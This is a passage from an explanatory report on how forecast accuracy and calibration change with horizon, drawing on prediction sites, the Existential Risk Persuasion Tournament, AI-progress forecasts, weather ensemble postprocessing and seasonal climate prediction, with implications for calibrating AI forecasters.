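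Calibration, meanwhile, got worse. Users overestimated how often events would happen, and did so by more at longer horizons. Dillon thinks one reason may be that most questions are about whether a particular event will happen, and people are reluctant to give a plausible event a very low probability when it has years to occur. The true overestimate may be larger, because long-range questions that close early tend to resolve yes.

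Dillon also fitted a separate correction for each horizon, using half of the data from users with at least 25 forecasts. The last column of the table applies these corrections to a forecast of 70%. The correction for forecasts of less than a year would lower it to 64%, and the one for forecasts beyond five years would lower it to about 49%. None of the corrections for language models described earlier allows for this difference. But Dillon's corrections are too crude to use directly, because they turn a 10% forecast made one to three years ahead into a negative probability, and the corrected long-range forecasts were still poorly calibrated on the other half of the data.

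Dillon found the opposite pattern in scores on Metaculus. Across 798 questions, the community forecast scored 0.151 at horizons under a year, and 0.167 and 0.169 in the two longer-horizon groups. Calibration was very good under a year but worsened at longer horizons in the same direction as on PredictionBook, with events happening less often than forecast.

### Why long questions can look easier

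*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, shows that the relationship between horizon and accuracy depends on what one compares. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score is close to zero (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). When whole questions are compared, those that took longer to resolve had slightly better scores on PredictionBook and no clear difference on Metaculus. But among forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites.

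These results are compatible because people ask different questions at different horizons. Suppose a site has fast questions, such as who will win a match, and slow ones, such as whether a country will leave a treaty. The slow ones are easier because the answer is usually no. The numbers below are invented Brier scores, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| | One month ahead | Three years ahead |
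|---|---|---|
| Fast questions | 0.18 (900) | 0.25 (100) |
| Slow questions | 0.06 (100) | 0.12 (900) |
| All forecasts | 0.168 | 0.133 |

Both types of question are harder to forecast three years ahead, but the overall score is better at that range because most of the three-year forecasts are about slow questions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. An AI forecaster's record could show the same pattern, so a good score on its long-horizon questions would be no reason to trust its long-range forecasts on the kind of question it usually answers a week before the outcome.

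The comparison within questions is the relevant one for transfer, but these websites have too few long-range forecasts to extend it very far. The median forecast in niplav's data was made about four months before the outcome, and three quarters were made less than a year before. niplav tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. For Metaculus, one curve gave 3.6 years and another fitted to the same forecasts gave 75 days.

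### Prices of distant events

Prediction markets have another problem, unrelated to forecasting skill. Traders' money is tied up until the outcome, which lowers the price of nearly certain contracts and, as Dillon notes, keeps traders away from distant questions. A price can therefore stay wrong for years even if traders know it is wrong.

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within five years, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 20 cents. A trader who knows the true chance can bet against the event by paying 80 cents for a 95% chance of $1. Her expected profit is 19%, or only about 3.5% a year over five years. If a savings account pays 5% a year, she won't make the bet. If the question closed in a month, the same bet would have an expected profit of 19% in a month, and traders would quickly correct the price.

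With interest at 5%, no such trader gains by betting either way while the price is between about 4 and 26 cents. Likewise, the price of an event with a 95% chance can sit anywhere from about 74 to 96 cents. In both cases the price can be off by much more toward 50 cents than away from it, so prices on distant events can look underconfident even when the traders aren't. A market that paid interest on the money it held would remove most of this bias.

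The size of the effect depends on the horizon, so it can't explain every price that is too close to 50%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found such prices in Kalshi's weather markets more than a month before they resolved, but a few months' interest is much too small to explain them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct test of superforecasters beyond their usual horizons is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, with some forecasts extending to 2100. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports that participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then joined a team that mixed the two groups. They could revise their forecasts at each stage and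 typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, at horizons of up to about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
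| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse in every row. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

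In both subjects, the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. So the superforecasters' lead over the public, which ForecastBench also found on questions that mostly resolved within months, lasted for two or three years.

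Individual forecasters, though, did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did better than the typical individual but still didn't beat the trend rule. The Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

Sempere points out that predicting no change works until something suddenly changes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. It has an 82% chance of not happening over ten years, in which case a forecaster who always said 0% will have a better record than one who correctly said 2%.

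### Does near-term accuracy identify the best long-term forecasters?

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-term results would indicate whose long-term forecasts to trust. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, while the median specialist gave it 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement of the results. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed few minds.

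Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw, with all correlations near zero. Short-term accuracy could still be a useful guide. The tournament was a weak test of this because its best and worst groups differed very little in accuracy, and 38 questions can't separate individuals well. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what the more accurate participants believe about 2100, and those beliefs could still be wrong.

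The organisers also rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. In both groups, those who were better at this gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The other possible sign of a good forecaster had no clear relationship with these estimates. Being good at predicting other participants' forecasts may also just mean having typical views.

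The answer can also depend on which forecasters are sampled. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group that expected more dramatic change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.

Tetlock and colleagues had tried something similar with nuclear war. In 1997 their nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had been more accurate made little difference to the longer-range estimates. The ranking of forecasters on rare catastrophes can also depend on a single event. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against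 0.73.

### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of progress with what different groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

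The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Problem in September 2026. Todd had forecast a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027.

In August 2025 he had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Most other forecasters had predicted lower scores than he did on both. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

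Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. He also chose which forecasts to review, and many of the misses share a cause, so the misses are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be.

Todd blames two mistakes for most of his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured benchmark progress in percentage points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

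### Is it the horizon or the subject?

The timing of Todd's errors suggests that these misses aren't a failure of transfer, in which forecasters who are good over months prove bad over years. AI passed his FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts for the end of 2026 within about four months of his making them. Unless he expected the scores to rise and then fall, he would have been too low on a four-month question as well, so the longer horizon can't be the main reason for the errors.

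The nuclear forecasts support the same conclusion. Those forecasters beat the base rate over a 25-year horizon, even though they had about a minute per country. Their subject changed slowly, for reasons that specialists understood, whereas AI changed quickly and at an increasing rate.

The horizon still matters indirectly, because it affects how soon forecasters can correct their mistakes. Todd noticed his within months because results kept arriving. The tournament's forecasters answered in 2022 and couldn't revise their official answers as evidence came in, so an error about the rate of progress had three years to grow. An AI system trained on quickly resolving questions will be in the same position when asked about 2031. It may have learned to correct its errors from feedback, but it will have to get the long-range forecast right without any.

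Habits learned on short-range questions may also have contributed. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where expecting little change is usually right, and they expected less change than the specialists did in both AI and climate technology. If this habit were the whole explanation, they should have underestimated progress in both fields, but they overestimated it in climate technology.

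Separating the two causes would require forecasts by the same people on the same subjects at both short and long horizons. Some of that evidence will come in 2030, when the tournament's next large group of questions resolves, about eight years after the forecasts. On one of these questions, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

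## How does weather forecast skill decay with lead time?

Weather services can make the comparison that is missing for politics and AI, because every day they forecast the same quantities one day ahead, two days ahead and so on, and within about two weeks they know how all of those forecasts turned out. In their records, skill falls as lead time (their name for the horizon) grows. Forecasts can stay calibrated at longer lead times, but this usually takes a separate correction for each one.

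### Why small errors grow

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates forward in small steps. The estimate is always slightly wrong, because no network of instruments measures the air everywhere. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed how such errors come to ruin a forecast. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), they grow exponentially at first and more slowly later. In the exponential stage, an error $e_0$ that doubles every $T$ days becomes

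$$e(t) = e_0 \, 2^{t/T}$$

In 1966 Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows sevenfold in two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to an extrapolation from this figure. But a constant doubling time alone sets no limit, because halving the starting error would always extend the useful forecast by another five days.

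Lorenz's 1969 paper explains why better observations can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely. Small structures in the atmosphere change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster. At the scale of a thunderstorm, an error doubles within minutes and then spreads to larger structures. Suppose errors take 7 days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, 3.5 days to reach the medium-sized systems from the next size down, and half as long at each smaller step. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days, which is the limit however small the initial error is. Each improvement in the observations adds only half as much forecast time as the one before. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that, in general, the forecast horizon is finite if the growth rate of errors rises fast enough as the errors get smaller.

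Physics-based models behave this way. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such models many times from almost identical starting states. The smallest initial differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and each further reduction in their size helped less.

Estimates of the limit rose from 7 days in 1957 to 10 days in 1967 and about 14 days in Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim note that Lorenz's model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, which he later acknowledged. They list more recent estimates:

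| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Current forecasts with a tenth of the starting error, mid-latitudes | about 15 days |
| Nearly identical runs of a detailed model, mid-latitudes | 17 days |
| The same, tropics | more than 20 days |
| Ensemble forecasts, which average out random errors | about 23 days |

The first row supports Lorenz's argument. With the error cut to a tenth, the total forecast range is only about 15 days. If every halving of the error added five days, that cut would add nearly 17 days to the current range.

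The two rows for nearly identical runs compare a model with itself, which assumes the model is perfect. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited*, call a horizon measured this way the potential horizon and treat it as an upper bound. The actual horizon comes from comparing forecasts with observations, and is shorter when the model has faults.

Vonich and Hakim also used a machine-learning model to produce hindcasts with skill beyond 30 days, but they chose the starting states using the later weather, which a forecaster could not know in advance.

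### When a forecast becomes worse than climatology

*Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) explains that errors stop growing when the forecast differs from the real weather as much as two randomly chosen weather situations differ from each other. By then the forecast is worse than climatology, the base-rate forecast.

To see why, measure both the forecast and the outcome as departures from the long-run average. Suppose both have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The forecast's mean squared error is then $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Climatology always predicts no departure, so its error is $\sigma^2$, and the forecast's skill is

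$$1 - 2(1-\rho) = 2\rho - 1$$

A forecaster who knows $\rho$ can do better by multiplying each predicted departure by $\rho$. This moves the forecast toward the average and lowers the error to $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, so the skill becomes $\rho^2$.

| Correlation | Skill of the raw forecast | Skill after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
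| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the correction makes little difference. At 0.5, the raw forecast still contains useful information but is no better than climatology, as were forecaster B's unadjusted forecasts at the middle horizon. The right correction depends on the lead time because the correlation falls as the lead time grows.

### Rain in Queens

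The US National Weather Service gives a daily probability of rain or snow for Queens, New York, up to a week ahead. Lai and colleagues scored these forecasts from June 2007 to March 2009. The skill column below assumes that a third of the days were wet, which is about normal for New York.

| Days ahead | Brier score | Rise from the previous day, with 95% interval | Approximate skill |
|---|---|---|---|
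| 1 | 0.125 | | 44% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 0.021 ± 0.010 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.012 ± 0.011 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.020 ± 0.012 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.010 ± 0.011 | 15% |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.015 ± 0.011 | 9% |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.007 ± 0.010 | 6% |

The rises to days 5 and 7 are too small to distinguish from chance, but the overall decline is clear. If only 30% of the days were wet, climatology would score 0.21 and the seven-day forecasts would have no skill. All the lead times cover the same period in the same place, so the long-range questions can't be easier than the short-range ones, as they seem to have been on PredictionBook.

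If a forecaster with these scores were calibrated, the discrimination term would equal the variance of the stated probabilities. Under the one-third assumption, the standard deviation of those probabilities would be about 31 percentage points one day ahead and 11 points seven days ahead, so most seven-day forecasts would lie between roughly 20% and 45%. A forecaster with the same scores who still often said 5% or 90% a week ahead would be overconfident. The scores don't show whether the actual forecasts stayed calibrated.

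### Current skill by lead time

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading global forecasting systems. It has long measured skill partly by the lead time at which the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal falls below 80%. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to the height at which air pressure drops to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, which shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. Many researchers use a looser limit of 60%. By that standard, Hassanzadeh and colleagues find that the machine-learned model Pangu-Weather has useful skill for 9.3 days when it forecasts in 24-hour steps.

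ECMWF now also runs its own machine-learned system, AIFS. Its medium-range errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based model, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that an ensemble version also beats the physics-based ensemble on most medium-range scores for accuracy and reliability. But ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* warns that physically impossible patterns can appear at long lead times, particularly beyond ten days.

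An improvement at short lead times can mostly disappear at longer ones. ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in November 2024. Haiden and colleagues report that, for winter near-surface temperatures in the northern hemisphere, the upgrade improved the ensemble's score by 11% one day ahead but only 2% ten days ahead. For wind, the score improved by 12% at one day and 6% at ten.

Differences in accuracy between models can also shrink with lead time. Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, compared models over the United States, with 293 forecasts at each lead time up to 15 days. Their own model, trained on detailed regional data, predicted temperature a little over four days ahead about as accurately as the US government's main physics-based model did one day ahead. This advantage shrank at longer lead times and was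 no longer significant after about seven and a half days. For wind near the ground, the new model kept an advantage of at least two days throughout. About 1.5 km up, the models' scores were indistinguishable beyond four days.

Testing models at one day would have identified the right one for wind two weeks ahead, but would have been little help in choosing one for temperature. The one-day scores alone don't show whether they will be a useful guide at two weeks.

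### How an ensemble gives probabilities

A single run of a weather model predicts rain or no rain. To get a probability, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the observations. ECMWF uses 50 such runs. In its physics-based ensemble, each run also varies uncertain settings within the model. If 35 of the 50 runs produce rain in Queens on Saturday, the raw probability is 70%.

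If an ensemble is calibrated, the real weather should look like one more member of it. The typical distance between the outcome and the ensemble's average should therefore match the typical distance between the members and that average. *Don't Waste Data* (2022) gives the formulas. For $M$ forecasts of a single quantity with $N$ members each, where $x_{mn}$ is a member, $\bar{x}_m$ is the ensemble average and $o_m$ is the outcome,

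$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (o_m - \bar{x}_m)^2} \qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{MN}\sum_m\sum_n (x_{mn} - \bar{x}_m)^2}$$

With many forecasts and many members, the ensemble's spread should equal its error at every lead time. A spread smaller than the error means the ensemble is overconfident.

Raw ensembles are often overconfident because their members share mistakes. If the model's map puts a mountain village 200 metres too low, every member will tend to forecast temperatures that are too warm there, and the spread among their forecasts won't reflect the error. Members can also miss the same local effects, such as a gust funnelled between two hills, because the model's grid is too coarse. Copies of one language model can share mistakes too.

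Another check is to count how often the outcome falls between the lowest and highest members. With 20 members, the outcome can take 21 ranks, 19 of them inside the ensemble's range, so it should fall inside 90.5% of the time. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) reports that wind gusts fell inside the range of the German weather service's ensemble only 67.9% of the time. *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* (2020) finds that in ECMWF's wind forecasts, the outcome ranked at or beyond the ensemble's extremes too often at every lead time from 1 to 15 days.

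An ensemble can also have too much spread. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's ensemble had too much spread in the main storm regions several days ahead, and that the 2024 upgrade reduced this excess by 10%. The same upgrade increased the spread of winds near the ground so much that some members became rather extreme, and ECMWF is likely to reduce that spread.

### Correcting each lead time

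Forecasters can also correct the ensemble's output. The standard method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting and colleagues introduced in 2005. It replaces the ensemble with a smooth probability distribution. For temperature this is a normal distribution, and *Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography* (2020) gives its mean and standard deviation as

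$$\mu = a + b\,\bar{x} \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{c^2 + d^2 s^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the ensemble's average and $s$ its spread. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct forecasts that are too warm, too cold or too extreme. The other two correct the spread: $c$ adds uncertainty that is the same every day, and $d$ scales the ensemble's own estimate.

The fitting works as follows:

1. Choose one place and one lead time, such as Zurich three days ahead.
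2. Collect past forecasts for that place and lead time with the temperatures that followed. The study above uses the latest 45 days.
3. Find the values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that would have given those forecasts the best average score.
4. Apply them to today's three-day forecast for Zurich.
5. Start again for the next lead time.

The score in step 3 is usually the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a temperature of $x$ or below and $y$ is the actual temperature, it is

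$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

Suppose the ensemble's average is 2°C and its spread is 1°C. Taken literally, this gives a 2% chance of frost. If EMOS, fitted to past forecasts, has $a = -0.5$, $b = 1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 1.2$, the corrected mean is 1.5°C, the corrected standard deviation is 1.56°C, and the chance of frost is 17%. Unlike Platt scaling, EMOS can change two forecasts of 2% by different amounts, depending on how much the ensemble members disagree in each case.

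*Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories* (2019) applies EMOS to the UK Met Office's ensemble. The table gives the CRPS (lower is better).

| Lead times | Raw ensemble | After EMOS | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.718 | 0.555 | 23% |
| Middle | 0.741 | 0.596 | 20% |
| Longest | 0.792 | 0.636 | 20% |

The corrected forecasts at the longest lead times are better than the raw ones at the shortest, so over this range, correcting the ensemble improves the forecasts more than the extra lead time worsens them.

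The CRPS mixes calibration with accuracy, but *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation* (2021) also measures calibration separately. It checks how often the actual wind speed falls within intervals that should contain it 83.33% of the time, the correct share for an 11-member ensemble. The raw ensemble's coverage missed this target and varied with lead time, but after correction it was close to the target at every lead time. The correction hardly changed the accuracy of the single best estimate, so nearly all of the benefit came from better calibration.

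Calibration can't replace lost information, however. In the study of ECMWF's wind forecasts up to 15 days ahead, the corrected forecasts were at first better than climatology (the historical frequencies for that time of year), but the advantage shrank and was gone after day 11.

### Using a correction at a different lead time

Whether a correction fitted to one-day forecasts also works at ten days depends on why the forecasts are wrong. Suppose a temperature ensemble is right about everything except local effects, which add an independent error of 1°C at every lead time. The ensemble's spread is 0.5°C one day ahead and 3°C ten days ahead.

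| | One day | Ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | 0.5°C | 3°C |
| Actual error | 1.12°C | 3.16°C |
| Spread multiplied by 2.24, the correct factor at one day | 1.12°C | 6.71°C |
| EMOS with $c = 1$ and $d = 1$ | 1.12°C | 3.16°C |

The multiplier corrects the one-day forecast perfectly but makes the ten-day forecast, which needed almost no correction, badly underconfident. The EMOS formula works at both lead times because it describes the cause of the error. But a forecaster could find the right $c$ and $d$ from one-day forecasts only if the spread varied enough from day to day. If the spread were always 0.5°C, the multiplier and the EMOS formula would fit the one-day record equally well.

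*A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) includes a test of whether corrections learned at short lead times still work at longer ones. Three methods for turning ECMWF's rain forecasts into detailed probabilities were fitted to forecasts 7 to 17 hours ahead, then applied up to 72 hours ahead without refitting. Two were neural networks, and their improvement over the raw forecast shrank as the lead time grew. The third, a statistical method called ecPoint, improved on the raw forecast by more at longer lead times. It was slightly worse than both networks at the shortest lead times but better than one of them by 72 hours.

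The best method in the range used for fitting was therefore not always the best outside it. This only partly tests calibration, because the score was again the CRPS, and the raw forecast used as the reference also gets worse with lead time. Three days is a short horizon, even for weather.

Wessel, Ferro and Kwasniok (2023), in *Lead time continuous statistical post-processing of ensemble weather forecasts*, also examined corrections fitted at one lead time and used at another. They found that the EMOS coefficients change smoothly with lead time, so a single model that takes lead time as an input could do about as well as a separate model for each one, with much less computation. Dabernig, Messner, Mayr and Zeileis (2017) first subtracted the climatological average and divided by the climatological standard deviation. One correction then worked about as well as separate ones for lead times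 from 12 to 120 hours.

Sharing data across lead times helps most when records are short. The Australian weather service fits a separate correction for each lead time in its seven-day river forecasts. *Multi lead time parameter inference for post-processing precipitation forecasts* (Shrestha, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) instead fits all lead times together, using the steady decline in the correlation between forecast and actual rainfall as lead time increases. On two river catchments, this did about as well as separate fitting with a long record, and was more accurate and reliable with less data.

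Sharing one model across lead times also has a drawback. Landry (2024) found that such a model did best at the middle lead times. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) warns that giving a network the lead time as an input may not be enough to make up for the forecasts' growing uncertainty. But training a separate network for each lead time would leave each one with about a twentieth of the data.

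The usual corrections for AI forecasters ignore the horizon, but these methods suggest that a developer could fit the Platt parameters as smooth functions of it, using forecasts from a week to a year ahead. However, the weather models that share data were fitted to cases from across the range they cover. Extending the curve from one year to five would be a much larger extrapolation, closer to the rain test than to the others.

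### Where the verified cases come from

The amount of data a correction needs depends on the weather variable and the lead time. In *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022), wind corrections worked best when trained on the previous 365 days, while rainfall corrections used 1,816 days, or almost five years. At longer lead times, a correction needs more data to improve on the raw ensemble because the relationship between forecast and outcome is weaker.

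A long record is useful only if the forecasting system stays the same, and weather services change theirs often. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) explains that after a change, services have to rerun the new model on past dates to refit the postprocessing coefficients. These reruns are called reforecasts. The paper proposes calculating the new coefficients from theory instead. In a simulated atmosphere, this worked almost perfectly for forecasts up to four days ahead, but errors appeared at longer lead times.

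Machine-learned systems have the same problem. ECMWF's machine-learned system, AIFS, takes its starting states from ECMWF's physics-based model. When ECMWF prepared a new version of that model, the first AIFS ensemble did worse with the new data, so ECMWF replaced both the model and the ensemble on the same day, 12 May 2026.

Weather services can check every lead time separately because they have so many outcomes. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes a shared archive that has collected ensemble forecasts from the world's main centres for 20 years. One forecast a day over that time gives about 7,300 verified cases at each lead time for every place. Errors are related across neighbouring days and places, which reduces the independent evidence, but there is still ample evidence to fit four coefficients.

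The same 20 years contain only four separate five-year periods. A developer who wanted to correct an AI system's five-year forecasts in the same way could use many questions, but they would cover very few independent periods. A language model's hindcasts are also harder to trust, because its training data may include what happened, while a physics-based model rerun for 2010 has no record of that year's weather.

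## Why can some distant climate outcomes be predicted?

Forecasters can say something useful about a whole season, and climate models from the 1970s predicted the warming of later decades fairly well, even though nobody can forecast the weather in London for a particular day next January. These longer-range forecasts are possible because they predict averages and rely on conditions that change more slowly than the air does.

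### Two kinds of prediction

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is about how the climate will develop from its present state, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second is about how the climate would respond to a change in outside conditions, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The second kind hardly depends on today's weather, but it is conditional on the assumed change, so a forecast for 2050 also requires predicting how much carbon dioxide the air will contain by then.

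The ocean warms and cools slowly, so its current temperature can still help forecasters after the details of the weather have become unpredictable. If the sea is unusually warm and likely to stay warm, a forecaster can use the average for warm-sea years instead of the long-run average. This helps little in forecasting a single day but much more in forecasting a season.

Suppose a warm sea raises a region's temperature by 1°C all winter, while daily temperatures vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5°C. Warm and cold spells last several days, so 90 days contain fewer than 90 independent pieces of weather. If the correlation between one day and the next is $r$, the effective number is about

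$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

With $r = 0.7$, 90 days count as about 16, and the random variation in the winter average is $5/\sqrt{16} = 1.25$°C.

| Forecast | Random variation | Chance of being warmer than normal |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 5°C | 58% |
| One winter | 1.25°C | 79% |
| Average of ten winters, if the extra 1°C lasts | 0.40°C | 99% |

Lorenz therefore expected the limit for climate forecasts to depend on the length of the period being averaged. He suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and that ten-year averages might be predictable twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

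With a steady trend, a forecast can even get easier as the horizon grows. Suppose the world warms by 0.02°C a year and each year also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1°C. The chance that the year $t$ years from now will be warmer than this one is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{0.02\,t}{0.1\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 56% after one year, 92% after ten and over 99.9% after thirty. The forecaster has to know that the trend will continue, though, and the rest of the calculation is easy.

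### Seasons

*A Unified Modeling Approach to Climate System Prediction* (Hurrell, Meehl and colleagues, 2009) says that a forecast for a season or a year depends much less on the exact state of the atmosphere than on the upper ocean, sea ice, snow and soil moisture. A forecast for a decade may depend on conditions throughout the ocean. The paper suggests, as a rule of thumb, that forecasters can predict at most about one life cycle of a phenomenon, so they might foresee how a developing El Niño will unfold but not the next one.

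El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and shifts weather patterns around the world. Forecasters can predict it six months or more ahead, as Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) note in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*. It is the leading example of a source of skill in seasonal forecasts. ECMWF's first seasonal forecasting system predicted the major El Niño of 1997–98.

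Weisheimer and Palmer graded the calibration of a later ECMWF system, using hindcasts for 1981 to 2010 with 51 ensemble members. The hindcasts started on 1 May for June to August and on 1 November for December to February. For each of 21 land regions, the ensemble gave the probability that the season would fall in the warmest, coldest, wettest or driest third of years. Weisheimer and Palmer then fitted a straight line to the observed frequencies. If the slope is $b$, events with a forecast probability $p$ happen with frequency

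$$\tfrac{1}{3} + b\left(p - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

A slope of 1 means perfect calibration, a lower slope means the forecasts are overconfident, and a higher slope means they are underconfident. By Murphy's decomposition, forecasts with slope $b$ have a skill of $(2b-1)V/\tfrac{2}{9}$, where $V$ is the variance of the stated probabilities. Forecasts taken literally therefore beat the base rate only if the slope is above 0.5, which is why that value matters in the grades. The third column below uses invented slopes to show what a forecast of 80% could mean at each grade.

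| Grade | Range of plausible slopes | Frequency after an 80% forecast | Real example of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, perfect | Includes 1 and is all above 0.5 | 80% (slope 1) | Warm winters in the Sahel |
| 4, still very useful | All at or above 0.5 but excludes 1 | 66% (slope 0.7) | Wet summers in East Africa |
| 3, marginally useful | Positive, but fits neither grade above | 47% (slope 0.3) | Dry winters in West Africa |
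| 2, not useful | Includes 0 | 33% (slope 0) | Dry summers in southern Europe |
| 1, dangerously useless | Negative | 19% (slope −0.3) | Dry summers in northern Europe |

Temperature forecasts did well. They most often got grade 4, only forecasts of cold winters in northern Asia got a 2, and none got a 1. Rain forecasts most often got grade 3, followed by grade 5, but they got grades 1 and 2 much more often than temperature forecasts did. Calibration at the same horizon therefore ranged from perfect to worse than useless, depending on the place and the variable.

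A system that nearly always gives the base rate can still get a 5 if its occasional bolder forecasts are right. Its average skill would be close to zero, but trusting it would not lead to bad decisions. A forecast with a slope of 0.3, by contrast, contains information but does worse than the base rate until someone corrects it. Weisheimer and Palmer caution that 30 years of hindcasts are too few to be sure that such a correction will work in new years. ECMWF has since replaced the seasonal system they graded, so the grades don't describe current performance.

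### The next ten years

Forecasts for the next decade combine both of Lorenz's kinds of prediction. The models start from the observed ocean, and they also include rising greenhouse gases. To see how much the starting state contributes, climate scientists compare these runs with runs of the same model that did not start from observations:

$$\text{skill from the starting state} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error with it}}{\text{mean squared error without it}}$$

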